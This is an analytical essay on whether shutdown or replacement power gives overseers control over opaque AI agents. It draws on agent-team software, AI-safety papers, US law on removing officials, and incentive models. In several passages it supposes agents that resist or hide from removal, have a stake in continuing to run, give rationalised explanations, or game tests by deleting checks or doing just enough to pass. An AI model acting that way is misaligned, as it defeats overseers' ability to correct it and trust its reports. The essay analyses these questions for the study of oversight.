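# Whether the power to shut down or replace AI components gives control over them

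## AI components, their overseers and the argument from removal

An AI component is a trained model, or an agent running on a model, that does part of the work of a larger system. Its overseer is the person, institution or other model with the right to stop it, replace it or give it instructions. Overseers often cannot tell why a component decides as it does, but they can usually switch it off. The argument from removal is that the power to remove a component at will gives control over it, so nobody has to understand the component to control it.

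The idea that the power to remove something gives control over it is familiar from employment and from government, where a president who may dismiss an official at will seems to command that official's work. It also has practical appeal, because turning off a program is quick, while understanding a large neural network is slow and uncertain. Whether removal can substitute for understanding depends on exactly what the overseer removes and on what "control" means.

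### A team of components

Suppose an engineer at a software firm wants to rewrite the log-in module of an application. She describes the job to a coordinating model, which assigns one agent to change the code, another to write tests, and a third to update the manual. A reviewer model checks the results for security flaws before anything reaches customers. The engineer can stop any of these five AI components at any time.

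Developers can already build something close to this. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the AI company's programming assistant in which one session leads the team, assigning tasks and combining the results. The other sessions, its teammates, work separately, message one another and can review one another's output. The user can open any teammate's transcript, message the teammate, interrupt it mid-turn or stop it with a single key.

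Such a team has several layers of oversight, which differ in strength. The engineer oversees all five components, and the coordinator oversees the agents it has started. The reviewer may not oversee any agents. In Anthropic's teams only the lead can manage the others, so a reviewing teammate can report a flaw but cannot dismiss the agent responsible for it. The lead's authority is also limited, because a teammate that receives its shutdown request can either accept and exit, or refuse and explain why. This is less than removal power, which is the ability to shut a component down or take it out of the system at any time and for any reason. The user's stop key is closer to removal power, since the documentation mentions no way for a teammate to refuse it.

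### Weights, instance, software and role

When the engineer "shuts down the coding agent", she could be ending any of four things. The first is the weights, the numbers in the network that training has fixed. They are stored in files, and one set can run the coordinator, all three agents and the reviewer at once. The second is an instance, which is one running copy with its own context (the text it is currently working from). The third is the ordinary software around each instance. This includes a loop that calls the model and passes its requests to tools (the harness), a closed-off environment where it can run code (the sandbox), and usually a log of the work so far. The fourth is the role, a job such as "reviewer" that any suitable component might fill.

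| | To shut it down | To replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withdraw the model from service, or delete every copy, so that nobody can start a new instance | Run the same roles on a different model |
| Instance | End the running process | Start another instance, on the same weights or on different ones |
| Surrounding software | Cut the model off from its tools, files and log | Connect the same model to another harness or sandbox |
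| Role | Abolish the job, or give it to a person | Put another component in the job |

The engineer's stop key ends an instance, but the role and the weights remain. In Claude Code, a user can define a role such as "security-reviewer" once, with its tools and instructions, and fill it repeatedly. To keep a particular model out of its teams, a firm has to leave that model off its list of permitted models, and Anthropic's software then picks a permitted one instead. Even this removes the weights only from the firm's own systems.

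Sometimes an instance is hard to remove even though it does not resist, because the software around it is built to resume stopped work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents that at first kept its log, harness and sandbox in one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container. Now, if a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. This is good engineering for reliability, but it also means that ending a process may not end the work. Claude Code has a similar feature on a smaller scale. If the lead agent messages a teammate that has stopped running within the same session, the software restarts the teammate and restores any saved conversation. If an engineer stops a coding agent without telling the coordinator, the coordinator may therefore restart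 it by sending it a message.

Philosophers have asked nearly the same question about chatbots as the one raised here, which is which of these things counts as the component. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users converse with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, not with the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, a new process that picks up the old log continues the old agent, while a new agent with an empty log is a different agent, even if it runs on identical weights. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the candidates (the model, the hardware instance, the virtual instance and the thread) and judges the question interesting but ultimately a dead end. He may be right as far as a theory of minds is concerned, but for removal the question has a practical answer in every case, because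 each candidate is shut down in a different way and an overseer can use the wrong method.

### Opacity and the four powers

A component is opaque when its overseer cannot tell from its internal workings why it decides as it does. When a conventional program rejects a password, a programmer can find the line of code that rejected it. The coding agent has no such line, because its choices are calculated from a vast set of numbers that nobody wrote and that training adjusted gradually to improve the outputs. These numbers need not be secret. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) points out that running an AI system can in principle leave a perfect log of every internal state, and that how much of the log people will understand depends on progress in transparency research. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the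 session log of its hosted agents holds every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run. An engineer can use that log to see what the agent did, but still has to work out why.

She can ask the agent, but its answer is another output of the same network, and nothing in how the network produces it guarantees that it names the cause of the decision. Suppose the coding agent deletes a password check and explains that the check was redundant. Asking again will not establish whether the agent deleted it for that reason or because the deletion made a failing test pass, with the explanation added afterwards in the form that programmers' explanations usually take.

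An overseer in this position may still have several powers. The engineer can stop the coding agent or replace it. She can also countermand one of its decisions, which means cancelling the decision but leaving the agent at work, for example by refusing it permission to delete a file. And she can direct it, which means telling it what to do and having it comply. Discussions of control tend to treat these powers as one, although an overseer can have one and lack another. Governments can close down a failing company that has become "too big to fail", for example, but, as Critch and Krueger observe, they cannot replace it with a better one.

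Someone can countermand a decision only if they see it in time. In Anthropic's agent teams, permission requests go to the user, and no agent can consent on her behalf. When a teammate has to plan before it acts, however, the software approves the plan in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The user can still refuse the edits and commands that follow, but she has lost the chance to cancel the plan itself.

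Direction is the most demanding of the four, because a component may receive an instruction without carrying it out. Leads in these teams sometimes start doing the tasks themselves instead of waiting for their teammates, and Anthropic suggests telling them to wait. Often that will be enough. Where it is not, the engineer falls back on stopping and countermanding, which only remove possibilities, so she may veto every flawed log-in module the agents produce and still not have one she can use.

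### Two accounts of control

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and they say good delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation that involves the system, especially when comprehension and instruction fail. The definition of control is circular, but the examples of shutting a system down, repairing it and dismantling it make the meaning clear enough. They also consider whether pulling the plug is just another instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics. They accept that description if pulling the plug is treated as a special case, because it overrides any input from keyboard, mouse or voice.

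Control in this sense is a fallback. An overseer can have it over a component that she neither understands nor manages to instruct, which is why the argument from removal looks strongest here. But Critch and Krueger argue that people generally want a shutdown to include a handoff, in which the work passes safely to humans or other systems, rather than a mere halt. If the software that flies an aircraft simply stops, the passengers are worse off than before. Critch and Krueger compare preparing for a handoff to a company writing down how an important employee does her job, in case she falls ill or turns uncooperative and somebody has to take over at short notice.

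In the more recent *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on losing control of AI seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability of the person in charge to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not guaranteed, and to reach them reliably. Influence over other things helps but is not enough, and they give the example of a farmer who has a splendid harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

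The two accounts differ on whether the engineer has control when she uses her stop key. Suppose that on Thursday the reviewer reports a suspicious change, and she halts all the agents. For Critch and Krueger this is control, because she recovered the situation after ordinary instructions had failed. For Chin and colleagues it depends on her goal. If she wanted to keep faulty code away from customers, she has control, because she set a goal and reached it. If she wanted a working log-in module by Friday, she has no more control than before she halted the agents, and possibly less, since they are no longer working on it. Chin and colleagues accept that someone may be in control at one level of goals and not at another, and that one party may be in control where another is not.

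Their account also helps identify what a stop key lacks. To be in control, an agent, team or institution must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means having enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole.

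The power to remove a component lets the engineer intervene, but the sensing and deciding have to come from elsewhere. Removal is also a single response, so it suits only problems that stopping the component can fix. Chin and colleagues distinguish between the responses a system could make and those it will in fact make, and they count only the latter as meeting Ashby's requirement. So if the engineer would never stop the coordinator because the release date depends on it, her power to stop it adds nothing to her control.

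On this second account, removal power is not strictly necessary either. Chin and colleagues state that people may keep control of what they care about without direct control over AI systems. The engineer might, for instance, keep an older log-in module ready for use. The argument from removal therefore depends on what "control" means. If it means a last resort, the argument is close to true by definition, at least for components that an overseer can halt safely. But people delegate work because they want it done, and an overseer who claims control over her components usually claims more than the ability to remove them.

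### The premises of the argument from removal

In its bare form the argument runs in a single step. The overseer can remove the component at any time and for any reason; therefore the overseer controls it. The step holds only if several other things are true, which its defenders can easily leave unspoken:

1. The overseer can tell when to remove the component.
2. The component will not prevent its removal.
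3. The replacement will be better.
4. The overseer can separate the component from the rest of the system.
5. Removal ends the harm.

It is hard to tell when to remove a component, even when nobody suspects it of misbehaving. Before they rebuilt their service, engineers at Anthropic monitored each session through a stream of events in which a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked alike. The engineer in the example has the agents' messages, the test results and the reviewer's report to go on. But the reviewer is another opaque component, and its failure to report a problem is reassuring only to the extent that she has reason to trust it. Some components may also act too quickly for people to respond. In a 1960 passage that Critch and Krueger quote, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack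 the data to intervene before the action is over. The right to remove a component "at any time" gives people little control over one that acts this fast.

The argument from removal assumes that the component will not prevent its removal, which may be false even for software. Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him, through legal technicalities or by influencing his colleagues. Formal research on interruptibility examines whether a learning agent learns from interruptions to avoid or seek them, while research on corrigibility examines how to build agents that do not work against correction or shutdown. A teammate that is halfway through changing a database may be right to refuse the lead's shutdown request, and its designers meant it to have that choice, but the assumption is still false if the lead wanted the teammate removed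 immediately.

The assumption that a replacement will be better matters most to an overseer who wants the work done, and it is hard to check because the models are opaque. In Anthropic's teams, a new teammate runs on the lead's model by default. If the engineer dismisses the coding agent for deleting a password check and starts another with the same instructions, she may well get the same weights with a clean context. That will help if the old conversation caused the problem, but she should expect the problem to recur if it came from the weights. She cannot tell which by inspecting the model.

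Components also can't always be removed without disrupting others. When one task depends on another, no agent can claim it until the earlier task is complete, so losing the coding agent may leave the testing agent idle. The coordinator is even harder to remove without disruption. In Anthropic's teams, the lead is fixed for the whole session, and nobody can promote a teammate to lead. The engineer can stop the coordinator whenever she wants, but she cannot replace it and keep the session going.

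Finally, removing a component ends the harm only if the harm depends on the component still running. A deleted password check stays deleted after the agent is gone. The tests the testing agent wrote to match the faulty code will still pass, and the other agents may already have acted on its messages. This counts against the overseer even on Critch and Krueger's account, because they speak of control over a situation, and the situation includes what the component has already done.

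### Removal as a threat

An overseer might also gain control without removing a component. On this version of the argument, the component behaves because it expects to be removed if it displeases the overseer. Chin and colleagues describe something similar in organisations. A delivery company influences its drivers indirectly, through constraints and incentives such as a bonus for meeting a delivery target, which make it likely that the drivers' own decisions will serve the company's goals. Dismissal could have the same effect, as a penalty for conduct the company does not want.

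If the threat of removal works, it is more useful to the overseer than the stop key. It might shape thousands of small decisions that she could never countermand one at a time, and it might bring her close to directing the component, since a component that wants to keep its place has a reason to do as she asks. It also spares her most of what she would lose by actually removing the component. But the argument then needs further premises. The component must have an aim that removal would frustrate, it must be able to tell which conduct would lead to removal, and it must expect the overseer to notice that conduct and carry out the threat.

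A human official with a salary and a career easily meets the first of these conditions. For the coding agent, it is unclear what the engineer would be threatening. Ending the instance does not change the weights, and the next instance has no information about what happened to the previous one unless somebody puts the record into its context or uses it in training. A threat can therefore affect the agent only through the text in its context or through dispositions that training has already left in the weights. Whether those dispositions include anything like a stake in continuing to run depends on the particular model, and is hard to determine because models are opaque.

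If a component does have such a stake, it is harder to assume that it will not prevent its removal. An agent that minds removal enough to change its conduct also has a motive to block the removal or hide whatever would prompt it. Threatening an agent that does not mind removal achieves nothing, although that agent will not resist. Employers face the same tension, but few employees who fear dismissal can stop it.

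## At-will removal of officials as a means of control

Government officials ought to be the best example of removal power giving control, because they have salaries and careers to lose and can rarely stop their own dismissal. American lawyers have argued since 1789 about whether the president must be able to dismiss officials at will, meaning without showing cause. Most of that debate concerns who has the legal right to remove whom, which doesn't help an engineer decide how far to trust a shutdown control. But lawyers on both sides also make claims about how the power of dismissal affects the people under it. These causal claims could be true or false under any constitution, and some could be true of AI components.

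### The chain of dependence

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. It lets him appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent, but it mentions their removal only in connection with impeachment. When the first Congress set up the first government departments in 1789, it therefore had to decide who could dismiss their heads. Some members thought dismissals, like appointments, needed the Senate's consent, while others thought Congress could choose any rule. James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power. He said that only a presidential power of removal would preserve "the chain of dependence", in which the lowest officers, the middle grade and the highest depend on the president, and the president depends on the community. His side won, and Congress passed bills that assumed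 the president had this power. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) relies heavily on this debate.

The Court made Madison's position law in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft upheld the dismissal. He reasoned that no president could execute the laws alone, so the president had to be able to choose the people who acted for him and to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The statute let the president remove its commissioners during their seven-year terms only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court upheld that protection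 because it saw the commission's work as closer to a legislature's or a court's than to the president's.

The exception lasted until 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner who had sued over her dismissal. President Trump had dismissed her and another Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He alleged none of the causes in the statute and told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, since it makes binding rules, enforces them and sues in the government's name, so its commissioners are the president's subordinates. If they could use his power against his wishes, Roberts argued, they would not be subordinate to him, and voters would not know whom to blame for the agency's actions.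 The majority left open whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which may belong to a separate tradition going back to the early national banks.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution contains no such rule. Alexander Hamilton had written during the ratification campaign that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers, and Congress and successive presidents had been setting up protected commissions since 1887. She allowed that at-will removal might be one good way for a president to carry out his duties, but denied that the Constitution forced Congress to provide it.

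The two sides hardly differ, though, on what removal does to officials. Sotomayor quotes the remark in *Humphrey's Executor* that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence against the latter's will". She sees this as a reason to protect commissioners, because some decisions should rest on expertise and impartial judgment, while the majority holds that the same dependence makes an official accountable. Both sides treat it as obvious that officials who can lose their jobs bend to the person who can dismiss them, and neither offers much evidence for it.

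### Loyalty to whoever can dismiss

Rao (2014) argues in *Removal* that the power to remove senior officials at will is both necessary and sufficient for presidential control of the executive branch. This is close to the bare argument from removal. Rao was a law professor when she wrote the paper, and later, as a federal appeals judge, she sided with the president when Slaughter's case came before her court.

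Rao calls the mechanism "a simple truth of administration". Statutes often let an official choose between several lawful courses, and the president cannot make all those choices himself. But an official will try to please the person who can dismiss him, so he will lean towards the president's policies even without instructions. If the president does give an instruction, the official has to follow it or risk dismissal.

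At-will removal gives control over an official only if nobody else can also remove that official. Rao quotes another law professor, John Harrison, who argues that officers exercising the president's power must be his agents "and agents of no one else". If Congress could remove them, they would become its agents too. Rao similarly reads the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* as holding that an officer with any executive power cannot answer to Congress. The same point applies to a team of AI agents in which both the engineer and the coordinator can shut down the coding agent. If that agent had anything to lose by being shut down, it would have to please two overseers, who might want different things.

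By calling removal "sufficient" for control, Rao means that it makes control possible. She accepts that it "has an uncertain connection to actual control." An official who opposes the president's policy can take the dispute to Congress and the public, so dismissing or even overruling him does the president political harm. A president who wants to avoid that harm has to negotiate. If he seldom dismisses anyone, his subordinates may grow bolder, and members of Congress may find it easier to influence them. Rao still thinks the Constitution is satisfied, because it leaves the president free to decide how much control to exert. She distinguishes her view from that of scholars such as Aziz Huq, who would leave the structure of agencies to politics rather than the courts.

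Stopping here may be sensible as constitutional law, but it does not help an overseer who wants to know what her subordinates will do. Control also remains possible with a stop key that the overseer won't press because the consequences would be too serious. But such a key does not give her actual control under Chin and colleagues' requirement that a response be one the overseer will in fact make.

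### Dismissal in practice

These texts contain some evidence about the effects of removal, mostly in passing. In a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court decision, Justice Neil Gorsuch notes that two agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission, have no statutory protection against removal. In practice they had generally been independent anyway. If the power to dismiss officials were enough to make them dependent, the commissioners should have behaved like cabinet members. But an appeals court had assumed that the Securities and Exchange Commission did have protection, and presidents may have believed the same, which weakens the example. Still, it suggests that what people expect a president to do matters more than his powers under the statute. Rao cites Adrian Vermeule, who attributes such cases to unwritten conventions that restrain politicians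 from bullying certain agencies.

Roberts argues that commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss are still subject to politics and often become more subservient to Congress. Although he does not use the argument this way, it counts against the idea that removal is the main source of control, because Congress cannot dismiss commissioners at will either. If Congress gains influence over them anyway, it must be using other means. Gorsuch mentions one, its power over spending, which he calls the most notable tool it has left. Presidents have other means too, including the choice of whom to appoint and a White House office that reviews proposed regulations.

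Dismissal can also work without frightening anyone. President Ulysses Grant, objecting to a law that required the Senate's consent for most dismissals, asked what faith an executive could put in "officials forced upon him". He worried that he could not trust them, and dismissal solves that problem whether or not they fear it. Both of the famous dismissals at the FTC were useful because they changed who made the decisions. Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey, an outspoken conservative whom an earlier president had appointed, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. In his letters to Slaughter and Bedoya, Trump did not ask them to change course. Their removal left only the two Republican commissioners, and the FTC had just two members when the Court ruled. Roosevelt wanted a successor with different views, but Trump could get the same effect by leaving the seats empty.

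A president who wants to replace a dismissed official is in a good position to choose someone, because anyone can examine the nominees' careers, speeches and party loyalties. An engineer who replaces one instance of a model with another has far fewer options, and the new instance may have the same weights as the old one.

Rao also discusses an official who was ready to obey for reasons that had little to do with fear. David Kessler, who ran the Food and Drug Administration, disagreed with President George H. W. Bush about nutrition labelling. He later wrote that he could not have disobeyed an order from the president, and that as a political appointee his only response to defeat would have been to resign. Rao takes this as a sign that presidents can direct their officials, and it probably is one. But Kessler was prepared to give up his job. He would have complied or resigned because of his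 understanding of what an appointee owes a president, which he brought with him to the office. The president's power to dismiss him may have supported that understanding, but it probably did not create it.

### The order that stays in force

Lawson, in *Command and Control*, agrees with Rao that the Constitution puts all executive power in the president's hands, a view known as the theory of the unitary executive. But Lawson rejects Rao's view that dismissal secures that power, arguing that it cannot and that defenders of the theory have been fighting for the wrong thing.

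Lawson describes four possible answers to the question of what a president may do when a subordinate has done something the president dislikes. The president may have no power to act, because Congress gave the decision to the subordinate. Or he may be able to fire the subordinate, countermand the decision, make the decision himself, or do some combination of these. According to Lawson, the debate has been almost entirely between doing nothing and firing, and the Constitution supports neither.

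Lawson rejects the first answer because a president who holds all the executive power must have some control over how others use it. To argue that firing does not give enough control, he imagines a president who can dismiss anyone at any time, for any reason or none. A subordinate issues a rule that contradicts this president's instructions, and he fires her when he finds out. People still have rights and obligations under the rule until somebody repeals it or a court strikes it down. The president can appoint a successor who will undo it, but this happens "in real time rather than instantaneously". In the meantime, an official has used executive power against the president's wishes, even though his power to remove her was unlimited.

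Replacing a fired official and reversing her decisions can take a long time. A new FTC commissioner needs the Senate's approval, and as Rao notes, an agency may have to go through further procedures before it can undo a regulation. Until then, the fired official's decisions remain in effect.

Countermanding closes this gap. In Lawson's version, a subordinate has no authority to act against an instruction the president has already given, so a rule that contradicts it is void from the start. The subordinate can stay, keep her salary and, in Lawson's phrase, "enjoy the view" from her office. He concludes that the Constitution gives the president control over actions, not personnel. He is less insistent about the fourth answer, that the president may himself take a decision that a statute assigns to somebody else. He believes the president has this power but doubts that presidents would find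 it especially helpful.

Lawson acknowledges that presidents do not seem to want the power he attributes to them. He knows of none who has expressly claimed it in this strong form, whereas presidents have fought for the power of removal since 1789, even risking impeachment. He thinks they have good practical reasons for preferring removal. It is better to have someone trustworthy in the job than to keep cancelling what an untrustworthy person does. Cancelling also only prevents action, so a president could void every rule that a hostile labour secretary issues but could not get her to issue the rule he wants. Lawson says he too would choose removal if he were president, but that this has no bearing on what the Constitution provides.

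Lawyers separated these powers long ago in the legal opinions he reviews. In 1823 a former army quartermaster, Joseph Wheaton, asked President Monroe to overturn the Treasury's settlement of his wartime accounts. The attorney general, William Wirt, advised that Monroe had no power to interfere, chiefly because a president could not do all the executive branch's work himself. One of Wirt's successors, John Mason, wrote in 1846 that the president had "the power of removal, but not the power of correcting" his subordinates' errors of judgment. Another, Caleb Cushing, took nearly the opposite view in 1855, holding that no department head could lawfully act against the president's will.

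Lawson finds Wirt's reasoning feeble, because a president's inability to review every decision does not show that he is forbidden to review one. That seems right as a point of law, but Wirt had noticed a practical limit on countermanding in any setting. Cancelling a decision takes some of the overseer's attention, whereas the threat of dismissal might influence decisions that nobody reviews.

### Whether countermanding would do better

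Rao's article came out nine years before Lawson's essay, but it answers an earlier version of his argument. Some of her replies are strictly constitutional. For instance, she says that executing a law means carrying it out, so undoing what an official has already done is not an exercise of executive power. Her other replies, which matter more here, are about how a power to cancel decisions would work.

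It would often be unclear which decisions the president could cancel. Presidents do not usually give officials direct orders, and officials rarely defy them openly. An official is more likely to ignore a suggestion, negotiate, or act against the general direction of policy. Rao observes that anyone who has worked in the White House or in an agency's leadership knows "many quiet forms of insubordination". A president who could cancel only acts of disobedience would therefore find few that were clear enough, while letting him cancel any decision he disagreed with would leave every decision open to cancellation.

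People outside government also rely on officials' decisions, such as a land grant from the interior secretary or a defence department contract for supplies. Rao argues that if a president could later declare that such a decision had been contrary to his wishes, nobody could tell which grants and contracts would last. Nothing in the theory would stop a president from cancelling his predecessor's decisions as well.

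Lawson's later essay partly answers these objections. In it, the president's veto applies only if he has given instructions. If he has given none, a subordinate who stays within her authority has done nothing wrong. This makes it easier to know which acts are void, but the veto then does nothing about quiet insubordination, which Rao says is the common kind.

Her best answer to the case of the fired official is that the president had already failed. If an officer is pursuing her own agenda, that is at least partly because the president did not "nominate wisely", direct her adequately or remove her soon enough. He could have asked for the officer's opinion in writing, learned what she intended, ordered her to do the opposite and dismissed her if she refused. A president who did all this would seldom face a standing order he hated.

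This is a fair description of good management, but in it the president exercises most of his control before he dismisses anyone, by choosing the right person, finding out what she means to do and telling her to do something else. Removal is the final sanction. He can remove her before her order takes effect only if he knows what she intends, and he learns that by asking her. An official who wants her order to take effect has good reason to give a reassuring answer.

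### From officials to AI components

Lawson's example closely fits the engineer's situation. If the coding agent merges a change she had told it not to make, shutting the agent down leaves the change in place, just as dismissing the official leaves the rule in place. Unlike a president, she can start a new agent in seconds without anyone's consent. That shortens the interval that troubles Lawson, if she has noticed the change and the new agent will undo it.

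Lawson's veto is harder to apply to software. A president's instruction can void an official's order in advance because courts, other officials and the public will treat the order as having no force. But if the engineer tells an agent not to delete any files and it deletes one, the file is gone, even if the agent had no authority to delete it. To get the same effect as the veto, she has to withhold permission to delete files, so that any attempt fails. Such limits are more dependable than instructions, but she has to think of them beforehand, and like the veto they can only prevent actions.

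Rao's mechanism transfers even less well, because it works through the threat of removal, and an AI component may have no stake in continuing to run. Even with human officials, the threat of dismissal may not discipline conduct that the overseer does not observe, a problem that people who model incentives treat more precisely than constitutional lawyers do. An overseer also cannot assume that a component has anything like Kessler's sense of what he owed the president, unless training has instilled it.

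AI could strengthen a president's control over government as well as weaken it. If agencies ran on AI agents that reliably did as they were told, the president could give one instruction and have it followed in every benefits claim and licence application in the country. No agent would leak the dispute to Congress or resign in protest, so most of the political drawbacks that Rao lists would disappear. Gorsuch warns that *Slaughter* leaves presidents with vast legislative and judicial powers that Congress had delegated to supposedly independent agencies. A president could use those powers far more thoroughly through obedient AI agents than through officials who merely feared for their jobs.

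That control would come almost entirely from the agents' obedience, not from the president's ability to remove them. The scenario assumes that the agents understand an instruction as he meant it and follow it even when nobody is checking. It also assumes that they take instructions only from him, and not from the company that trained them or whoever maintains the software, which is Harrison's condition applied to AI agents. Having the right to switch the agents off does not make any of these assumptions true. If the agents are opaque, the president also cannot confirm the assumptions by inspecting them, and he may not learn that an agent has departed from his instructions until its decision is already in force.

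## Whether the threat of removal guides hidden conduct

A president with obedient agents in every benefits office would still see almost none of their decisions. People who supervise other people have always had this problem, and many rely on the threat of dismissal to influence work they never look at. Rao's claim that officials try to please whoever can dismiss them assumes that this threat works. Economists and political scientists have worked out when it does, and the conditions are hard to meet.

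Dismissal can improve conduct through deterrence, incapacitation or selection. Only deterrence involves a threat. It works when people behave well because they expect to lose their jobs otherwise. Incapacitation separates a bad official from the powers he was misusing, whether or not he cared about being dismissed. Selection works when the successor is better than the official who left. At the FTC, Roosevelt's dismissal of Humphrey was a case of selection, and Trump's dismissals were cases of incapacitation. Both effects begin only after the dismissal, so removal power can guide conduct that nobody has noticed yet only through deterrence.

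### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe, such as how carefully a mechanic checks the brakes. Hidden information is anything the agent knows and the principal does not, including the agent's own aims. For example, a mechanic may secretly work for a rival garage. The threat of dismissal gives a lazy mechanic a reason to work, but it gives the rival's mechanic a reason to appear hard-working until he has done what the rival sent him to do.

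*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom 1979) is the standard analysis of hidden action. In its model, the principal sees only an outcome, which depends on both the agent's effort and luck. One example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay a flat fee and penalise him for slacking. Since she sees only the breakdown, she has to base his pay on how long the machine ran. With Holmstrom's numbers, the flat fee would be 1/4, while the best contract without observation pays 1/16 if the machine fails immediately and more the longer it runs. The repairman then bears the risk of bad luck, and he still makes only half the effort he would make if observed.

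The contract penalises outcomes according to how strongly they suggest slacking. If f is the probability of an outcome at the expected level of effort, and f<sub>a</sub> is the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises, the bonus or penalty follows the ratio f<sub>a</sub>/f. A breakdown that careful and careless repairmen suffer equally often should therefore not affect the repairman's pay. Holmstrom also proves that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In the special case where some outcomes can happen only if the repairman has slacked, a severe enough penalty for them makes him work as though the owner could see him, so she loses nothing by not watching.

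### How large the threat has to be

Holmstrom's principal adjusts pay, but the same reasoning applies to dismissal. Suppose an agent would gain b from some piece of misconduct. Let V be what staying in the job is worth to the agent, compared with losing it, and let p be the chance that the overseer detects the misconduct and removes the agent for it. An agent who cares only about these pay-offs complies if

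p × V ≥ b.

If b is 5 and V is 20, p must be at least 0.25. With b still at 5, V must be at least 50 if p is only 0.1, and at least 500 if p is 0.01. The agent must therefore value the job more when the overseer detects less misconduct. p depends equally on how often the overseer detects misconduct and how often she then dismisses the agent. If she detects half of all misconduct but dismisses the agent in only a fifth of those cases, p is 0.1.

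Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built a theory of unemployment on a condition of this kind. Their workers can either work, at a cost of effort e, or shirk, in which case the employer catches and fires them at a rate q. A worker who compares the lifetime value of the two courses will work only if

q × (V<sub>E</sub> − V<sub>U</sub>) ≥ e,

where V<sub>E</sub> is the value of having the job and V<sub>U</sub> the value of being unemployed. The value of staying is the gap between the two. If a fired worker can walk into an identical job the next morning, the gap is zero and everyone shirks. Each firm therefore tries to make dismissal hurt by paying more than the others. When they all do this, their wages no longer differ, but labour has become dearer and firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment supplies the penalty that the higher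 wages alone could not.

The condition can also be written as the lowest wage at which workers do not shirk:

w ≥ rV<sub>U</sub> + (r + s + q) × e/q,

where r is the interest rate and s is the rate at which workers leave for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Take an effort cost of 1, an interest rate of 0.05 and an unemployment value of zero. If workers leave at a rate of 0.15 a year and the employer catches shirkers at a rate of 0.5, the wage has to be at least 1.4. If the detection rate falls to 0.1, the wage has to be 3. It also has to be 3 if detection stays at 0.5 but the leaving rate rises to 0.95. High turnover can thus do as much damage as poor monitoring, because somebody who will soon be gone anyway has little reason to behave.

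Threatening to remove AI components may be a weak way to discipline them. The coding agent in the engineer's team will stop running when the log-in module is finished, so it has hardly any future in the job to lose. If the engineer stops it early, the coordinator can start another instance on the same weights within seconds. If the agent counted that instance as itself, it would lose little by being stopped, like the worker who is rehired the next morning. If it did not, it could lose only the rest of its session.

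The power to remove components for any reason is also a weaker deterrent than it seems, because p is, strictly, the amount by which misconduct raises the chance of removal. Suppose an overseer removes 35 per cent of misbehaving components, but also removes 20 per cent of well-behaved ones because a newer model has come out or money is short. Only the 15-point difference deters misconduct, so V must now be above 33 to outweigh a gain of 5. An overseer who wants her power to influence conduct has to use it predictably, which means giving up some of her freedom to remove components for any reason.

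### Voters and officeholders

Elections resemble at-will removal, since voters need no cause to dismiss an incumbent. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models an officeholder who sees how favourable circumstances are and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, effort multiplied by circumstances, and re-elect the incumbent if that result reaches a threshold.

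Suppose voters keep an officeholder only if his effort multiplied by the value of his circumstances reaches a bar of 10. He needs an effort of 2 when circumstances are worth 5, and an effort of 5 when they are worth 2. If keeping office is worth an effort of at most 4 to him, he makes no effort when circumstances fall below 2.5. He never does more than the bar requires. Voters therefore get nothing in many years if they set the bar too high, and little in any year if they set it too low. A coding agent that responded to the threat of removal this way would do just enough to pass the engineer's tests, and would stop trying when they looked too hard to pass.

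Ferejohn assumes that all politicians have the same aims and abilities, so a successor is no better than the incumbent. Voters have leverage only because somebody else is willing to take the job. The threat of removal can therefore work even if the replacement would be no better, which is useful to an engineer whose spare agents all run on the same weights. But the overseer must be willing to carry out the threat. Ferejohn's voters lose nothing by switching to an identical politician, but the engineer may lose a day's work by replacing an agent, and an agent that could anticipate her reluctance would take the threat less seriously.

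Ferejohn also raises a problem with last terms, which he takes from earlier work by the economist Robert Barro. A politician in a known last term has no re-election to hope for, so nothing restrains him. Voters who foresee this will not give him that term, which makes the one before it his last, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoids the problem by assuming that the contest has no fixed end, as when lasting parties discipline their own members, but an agent started for a single task is always in its last term.

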